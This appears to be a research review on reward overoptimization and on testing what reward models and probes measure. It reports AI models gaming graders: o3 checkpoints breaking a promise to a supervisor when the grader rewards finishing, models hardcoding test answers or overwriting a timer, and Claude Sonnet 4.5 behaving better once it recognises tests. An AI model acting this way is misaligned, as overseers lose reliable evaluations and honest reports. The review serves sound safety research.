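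They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward when training penalizes the chi-squared divergence from the base policy, χ² = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1. For a single choice among answers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound of this kind. If ρ is the correlation before training, and the units are standard deviations before training, then

gain in true worth ≥ ρ · (gain in score) − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²).

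In the three-answer example, this guarantees a gain of at least 0.44 in true worth at β = 1/3, where the actual gain is 0.49. At β = 0.1, it guarantees only that the loss is at most 1.29, and the actual loss is 1.27. As β falls from 1/3 to 0.1, the KL divergence rises from 0.91 to 6.8, while χ² rises from 4.6 to 972. The χ² penalty punishes a policy much more heavily than the KL penalty does for making very rare answers common.

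Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend penalizing changes in how often the policy reaches each state, not only changes in its choice of actions, because one unusual action can lead to a long stretch of unusual states. This worked better in all their test environments, which included traffic control and blood glucose regulation. A developer still has to estimate the correlation without knowing the true reward.

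Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the usual KL penalty can fail completely if the score's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error falls too slowly as its size grows. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². A policy can raise the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred, which adds at least 10 to its average score with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If it instead raises the chance of an error above a million, it can gain as much with a divergence of about 0.00015. The score can therefore grow without limit while the policy hardly improves. If the chance of an error above t falls exponentially, as e^(−t), either change requires a divergence of about 10.

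They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true worth, and true worth has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true worth without limit. Two open reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed scores. They searched for text that would get an extreme score from one of the models, but using the best result in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.

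Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption probably fails in practice. It fails in the three-answer example, where no error is larger than 3 but the worst answer has the largest error, so light tails alone are not enough to prevent failure.

The amount a policy drifts can also be a poor guide to the risk of failure. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a small change may favour an exploit that was already fairly common, while a large one may go in a direction where the score is accurate. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that a 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimized, while a smaller and a larger model had not collapsed at similar KL divergences. A drift penalty also doesn't help when the change comes from outside the policy, as when someone swaps the doors.

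### Why moderate optimization is often harmless

An imperfect signal need not cause true quality to decline. Wahi gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which never changes the choice between them. Wahi also cites Khalaf and colleagues, who analyzed selecting answers by an imperfect score and found that, depending on the errors, true quality can keep improving, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover.

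Best-of-N is fairly safe at moderate N because it can't return an answer the model hasn't produced. In the three-answer example, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers gives a good answer 98% of the time and a mean true worth of 0.96. That is better than training achieves at any β, because the size of the exploiting answer's lead in score doesn't affect which answer best-of-N picks. The mean true worth doesn't fall back to zero until about N = 693, and at N = 1,000 it is −0.26. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that best-of-N also came close to the highest score theoretically possible for a given drift.

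In Gao and colleagues' experiments too, the gold score rose before it fell. Moderate optimization of a reasonable signal usually helps, but neither the signal's accuracy on ordinary answers nor a rising score on that signal shows when further optimization will start to hurt.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Researchers usually recognize overoptimization by a fall in true performance. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, describe a failure that this test misses. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers, using Robometer, a reward model that scores video frames of the attempt. For comparison, they also trained it on the simulator's record of whether it had completed the task.

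| Reward | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in failures that opened another drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer had passed the usual accuracy check, with an AUROC of 0.85 for separating successes from failures. But most failures before training were attempts that achieved very little. These are easy to recognize, and the AUROC for separating successes from them was about 0.91. Only about 17% of failures were wrong-drawer failures, for which the AUROC was just 0.54. The overall figure is the weighted average, 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

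The reweighting formula from the three-answer example explains the rest. Under weak optimization, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all competing outcomes. Shapira and colleagues found the same condition for sycophancy. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Training therefore made both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common, and they replaced low-scoring failures. Wrong-drawer failures didn't have to be rare or score higher than successes for this to happen. In a variant where stronger optimization concentrated the policy on its highest-scoring behaviour, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and success fell.

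The formula needs only the untrained policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could use it before training. It was right in all nine of their main comparisons, seven of which they had predicted in advance. In one version of a block-stacking task, it correctly predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong block. The share of attempts in which the robot did so rose from 20% to 69%.

They also found a repair. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction hadn't named back in its original place in the simulator, rendered the images again and scored those. Training on these scores raised success about as much as training on the simulator's record, and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. The results carried over to a real robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after ordinary Robometer training and 10.8% after the repair. The study covers only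 two tasks, and the repair needs a simulator.

### When a policy models its grader

In the examples so far, the policy happened on an exploit during training, which then reinforced it. A policy that understands how it is graded could instead work out an exploit in advance. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

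Such a policy could be doing what its developers want or what it thinks the grader rewards. Both predict the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two readings by changing what a model believes. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

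The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, finetune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a feature f and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants its opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two. The measure is

rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the grader wants the opposite.

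A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Instilling a belief only about the grader's preference wouldn't be enough, because a helpful model might infer that users share it. Putting the preference in the prompt wouldn't work well either, because the model might recognize a test.

The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right target. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because that training had been the least effective.

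They then tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
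| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The same happened in a task about falsifying reports. On neutral choices of coding style, the tendency to side with the grader also grew on average, though the trend was unclear on some tasks. The results come from unfinished checkpoints, so they don't show how the released o3 would behave. The invented documents may also favour one authority in a way the researchers didn't notice.

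Whether this makes reward the model's goal is a separate dispute. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent trained by reinforcement learning need not seek reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those may steer the agent toward something else. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both. An agent rewarded for eating pizza, for example, would have to choose the reward over the pizza.

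In a later post, *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner applies this to models that cheat on programming tests. Writing the expected answers into the code is an unintended way to pass, but it doesn't show that the model is optimizing for reward itself. When Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step toward editing its own reward function, the model made the edit in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner does concede that the original essay was mistaken on one point, because language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce thoughts about it.

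Some readers replied that the distinction may matter less than it seems. One suggested that o3 wants to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, which could be dangerous for similar reasons. Another mentioned a model that was told to speed up a program and overwrote the timer instead.

In the promise experiment, when the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it kept its promise 91% of the time and left the task undone. A model that only wanted to solve the task would have broken its promise. This behavior is closer to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer than cheating on tests is, but the evidence comes from a few tasks after unusual finetuning, and the model didn't tamper with its reward.

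The experiment also can't show whether the checkpoint valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues deliberately include both in their definition. Either way, a model's good behaviour when it believes it is being graded is weak evidence of how it will behave when it believes it isn't.

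## How to test what a signal measures, and whether safe use requires it

Højmark and colleagues learned what drove a model's behaviour by creating cases in which pleasing the grader and pleasing OpenAI's leadership called for different actions. Researchers can also test a signal by changing its training labels, the text it scores or the activations it reads. These tests rule out different mistakes, and researchers can still be wrong about what a signal measures after it passes several.

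### What each test rules out

The most direct test is a case where rival readings predict different scores, like the yellow apple. It refutes any reading that predicts the wrong score, but the correct reading may be one that nobody has thought of. One probe that von Klinski and colleagues tested passed three such tests and still turned out to track something else.

Another worry is that a probe has memorised its labels instead of finding information in the activations. A probe for parts of speech might simply learn that "walk" is a verb. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give every distinct word a random part of speech, relabel the whole text accordingly and train the same kind of probe on it. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

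selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the target property. But random labels break the link to every property at once, so comparing a probe's results with them can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together. Jayabahu's probe could be highly selective on conversations with allies whether it had learned the secret bit or the prescribed answer.

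Low selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones. The small gap made it look like the least selective method in the study, although another test had shown the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

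Controls are more informative when researchers design them to test a particular rival explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. Copying worked more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe might have detected only position. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, so that the labels still reflected position but nothing else about the activations. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. Position can't fully explain their success, though some other feature might.

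Comparing a signal with a random one, as Shao and colleagues did with random rewards, can show that the signal contains something useful, but not whether it measures sugar or redness.

Changing one feature of an answer can show whether that feature affects the score. Fein and colleagues, for example, added a hedge to correct answers. But such edits rarely change only one feature. A hedge also makes the answer longer, so adding a neutral phrase of the same length to other answers would help separate the effect of hedging from that of length.

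Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction and watching how its behavior changes. Any large push can disrupt a model, so they need to compare the effect with that of pushes of the same size in random directions. If the behavior doesn't change, the model may not use the information, or it may have another copy elsewhere.

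Measurement theory offers a way to combine such evidence. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea of *construct validity* in 1955 for qualities, such as anxiety, that have no perfect yardstick. They argued that a test earns its interpretation through a network of predictions about how its scores should relate to other things. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea to machine learning. Two of its components are especially useful here:

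- **Convergent validity** requires a score to agree with other measures of the same quality. This counts against readings on which the measures should differ, but two measures can share a flaw, as when several reward models all favour a confident tone.
- **Discriminant validity** requires a score not to track things it shouldn't. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) puts this as a question: "What else is the measurement capturing?" Researchers can answer it only for the alternatives they think to check.

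### Testing an honesty score

Suppose a company trains a probe to produce an "honesty score" for a chatbot's answers. The training questions have well-known answers, and every user asks for the correct one. Half the answers in the training set are true and half are false. The true answers are therefore also the ones that the model believes, that obey the user and that most people accept, so the score could measure belief, obedience or popularity.

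The company first tests the probe on new questions. The probe gets an AUROC of 0.97, while one trained on shuffled labels gets 0.51. If the second probe had also done well, the company would have suspected a flaw in its test. The results show that the first probe has learned something general, but all three readings predict these results.

Next, the company needs independent evidence of what the model believes. It asks the model each question in a new set 20 times, in different neutral wordings, and keeps the questions that the model answers the same way at least 19 times. It then builds three sets of 200 pairs of answers. The percentages below are the share of pairs in which the first answer scores higher.

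| Situation | First answer | Second answer | Belief predicts | Obedience predicts | Popularity predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure question; the user asks for a wrong answer | The model's own | An invented one | Near 100% | Near 0% | About 50% | 30% |
| A question with a popular myth; the user will accept either answer | The model's own | The myth | Near 100% | About 50% | Near 0% | 92% |
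| A question with a known answer; the user specifies round or square brackets | Correct, in the requested brackets | Correct, in the other brackets | About 50% | Near 100% | About 50% | 81% |

In the last set, half the users ask for round brackets and half for square ones, so a preference for one shape can't produce the result. With 200 pairs, a true rate of 50% would rarely give a result outside 43% to 57%.

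The first row refutes the belief reading, because the score is usually higher for an invented answer than for one the model believes. The second row refutes the popularity reading. It also refutes obedience as a complete explanation, because both answers obey the user but the model's own answer nearly always scores higher. The score apparently responds to both obedience and something close to belief, and obedience usually has the larger effect when they conflict.

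The company can then subtract the probe's direction from the model's activations while the model answers. If the model starts to lie, and subtracting random directions of the same size has no such effect, the model probably uses what the probe detects. If nothing changes, the score may still contain information about honesty, but the company has no evidence that it controls what the model says.

Suppose the company now adds requests for wrong answers to the training data, so that belief and obedience no longer go together. The first result rises from 30% to 96%. This is weaker evidence than 96% on the original test would have been, because the new probe was trained on that kind of conflict. The company needs to test it on a new kind, such as a role in which the model plays a character with false beliefs. It may also decide that the original score is good enough for a product whose users never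 ask for wrong answers.

### When nobody can label the deciding case

The company could build its tests because people knew the answers to the questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem in which the most important cases have no trustworthy labels.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a vault. One part, the *predictor*, forecasts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. A complicated plan might leave a convincing fake in front of the camera while a thief takes the diamond. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must represent the swap in some way. The developers therefore train a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

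Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's representation of the diamond's location and translates it into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
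| A thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | "No" | "Yes" | None they can trust |

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on every case that people can label correctly, because what a person would believe in those cases is also what happened. Their loss on those cases is therefore the same. But if people mislabel 10 cases in 1,000, the simulator's answers will match those 10 labels and the translator's won't, so training will favour the simulator.

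One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way that other people would miss, and then label the result. Suppose there are 100 possible software flaws, and the operator exploits one that the observer hasn't considered. The observer will be fooled, so a reporter that imitates this observer will mislabel the case. But a reporter that imitates a better-informed person could check all 100 flaws. It would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

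AI assistants could help people understand more, and therefore label more cases. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary training may find useful knowledge much more efficiently than any assistant can explain it. The predictor could then continue to use knowledge that the people who label its cases lack.

Other proposals change the training objective so that it favours the direct translator even when both reporters fit the labels.

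| What training penalizes | Why this might work | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Translation needs a dictionary, while simulation needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor's concepts are strange enough, the dictionary may be longer |
| Computation | The translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Looking it up in a huge predictor may take longer than imitating a person |
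| Use of the predictor's last steps | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it forecasts the video | If a thief disables the camera first, what people will believe is settled before the theft |
| Working with many different predictors | A dictionary fits only one predictor, while a simulator needs only the video | A simulator could memorise the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
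| Inconsistent answers to similar cases | A simulator reports tampering only where people could notice it | A simulator could learn to pass the consistency checks |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A simulator could exploit the reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

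These objections describe possible failures but don't show that any is likely. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can think of one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that still work on systems far more capable than people. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that this worst-case problem has a solution. Ordinary training might happen to produce the direct translator much more often than the worst-case standard suggests.

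Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe provides some encouraging evidence, because it detected models' false denials of hidden goals, which a pure simulation of a reader would not have done. But the researchers had chosen or planted goals that people understood, so they could check the answers. The evidence doesn't extend to facts that no person could verify.

### Whether strong optimization needs an exact target

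John Wentworth argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* that a rough target may be good enough for weak optimization but not for strong optimization. Strong optimization needs what Wentworth calls the target's *true name*, a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended however hard anyone optimizes for it.

In Wentworth's example, an electronic device leaks radio signals. Its designers ensure that the leak has zero correlation with the secret data inside, but an attacker recovers the data from more complicated statistical patterns. Suppose the secret X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is Y = X². Their correlation is exactly zero, but whenever Y is 0, the attacker knows that X is 0. *Mutual information* measures everything that one quantity reveals about another, and here it is 0.92 bits. If the mutual information were zero, an attacker could learn nothing about X from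 the leak.

One reader objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample, and that real devices never achieve it exactly. Wentworth replied that approximation is acceptable as long as it holds everywhere. Let u be true worth, û the score, x̂ the option with the highest score and x⋆ the best option. If the score is never off by more than ε, then

u(x̂) ≥ û(x̂) − ε ≥ û(x⋆) − ε ≥ u(x⋆) − 2ε.

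The loss from optimization is at most 2ε, however strong the optimization is. This reply makes the position easier to defend but weaker, because it now requires a limit on the largest error instead of an exact definition.

Such a limit is still very hard for a chat reward model to meet. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, the score was off by 3 for the exploiting answers, so the guarantee allows a loss of 6, even though the best and worst answers differ in true worth by only 2. On Wentworth's view, good accuracy on ordinary answers can't justify optimizing a reward model without limit. Developers would need to bound its error on every answer that the policy might learn to write.

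The critic in PPO suggests a qualification. To prove that it is safe as a baseline, we need to know exactly how training uses the signal, but all we need to know about the signal itself is that it doesn't depend on the action.

Another reader of *Why Agent Foundations?* doubted that real systems could withstand unlimited optimization, but still defended exact concepts. The reader argued that such concepts let engineers prove that a system is safe under stated assumptions, and make it clearer what to reconsider if an assumption turns out to be false.

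### Judging methods by what they achieve

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that partial understanding is often enough. It recommends judging methods by how well they perform on a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a larger safety goal.

When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to build a vector for the model's awareness of being tested, then subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The team understood little about how the model worked, but the method helped repair an important evaluation.

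Google DeepMind's experience supports the same conclusion. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into components that people hope to interpret. It reduced the error in reconstructing activations from these components, but couldn't tell how useful that was. The team learned more from a proxy task. It had predicted that probes built from these components would work better on unfamiliar data, but they generally didn't.

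One objection to proxy tasks is that they are imperfect signals too. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a largely favourable reply, warns that the more researchers optimize for a task, the more likely the task is to drift from the goal behind it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that competition on proxy tasks preserves methods that score well instead of methods that produce understanding.

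Google DeepMind acknowledges the first danger. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends regularly looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge. On the concern about understanding, it responds that a task can test understanding directly. For example, researchers can try to discover a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model.

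The Sonnet case also shows that this approach depends on knowing what the tests measure, even if researchers may not need to know how the model works. Anthropic had to realize that the 0% score, which looked like success, partly measured the model's ability to recognize tests. The 8% score also needs interpretation, because the vector might have contained concepts related to misalignment and so caused some of the behaviour. Google DeepMind thinks this didn't happen but considers it an important possibility to check.

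The pragmatic view supports using a deception probe that reliably stops sabotage, whatever the probe detects. Certifying that an agent's statements are true would require a different proxy task, with honest and dishonest statements about the same work.

### Whether success is evidence of truth

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about theories. Scientific realists think that successful theories are at least approximately true. *How to Remain (Reasonably) Optimistic* (Worrall, 1994) describes the puzzle that motivates them. If nothing like an electron exists, how could theories about electrons have made so many correct predictions?

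Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, answered with a list of theories that had succeeded although we now think their central objects don't exist. They include the phlogiston theory of chemistry, the caloric theory of heat and the theory that light is a vibration in an invisible ether. Fresnel's version of the ether theory made the surprising but correct prediction that a bright spot would appear at the centre of a round disc's shadow. Laudan suggested that for every highly successful theory whose objects we still accept, one could find half a dozen successful theories whose objects we now reject.

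The six-to-one ratio is weak evidence because it depends on how one counts theories and defines success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* points out that the ancient theory of bodily humours never had evidence comparable to that for modern medicine. But a few strong cases, such as Fresnel's, are enough to show that impressive success doesn't guarantee a true account of what exists.

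Worrall's reply, following Poincaré, is that the part of Fresnel's theory that did the work survived. One of Fresnel's equations gives the amplitude of reflected light relative to incoming light, for light polarized at right angles to the plane of reflection:

r = −sin(i − t) / sin(i + t),

where i is the angle at which the light arrives and t is the angle at which it continues into the new material. Maxwell's theory has no need of Fresnel's vibrating solid, but it gives the same equation. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* quotes, Worrall says the continuity was "one of form or structure, not of content".

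Learned reward functions fit Worrall's account well. Knox and colleagues reinterpreted the scores as advantages but kept the formula that relates scores to preferences. Random rewards fit Laudan's account better, because the idea that the reward identifies correct answers contributed nothing to the gain, and researchers keep no part of it in the explanations they now propose.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that replies like Worrall's rely on hindsight. He argues that people use today's theory to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which produced its success, so the two judgments naturally agree. Psillos answers that historians can identify the parts that produced a success by studying the original derivation, without asking what later theories kept.

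Developers can check what each use of a signal requires before they have a better theory of what it measures. In the reward-function case, fitting the scores to preferences requires only that differences in total score predict people's choices. Adding up the scores over episodes of any length also requires the scores to include the right constant. A developer who checked each step could have predicted the endless loops without knowing that the scores were advantages.
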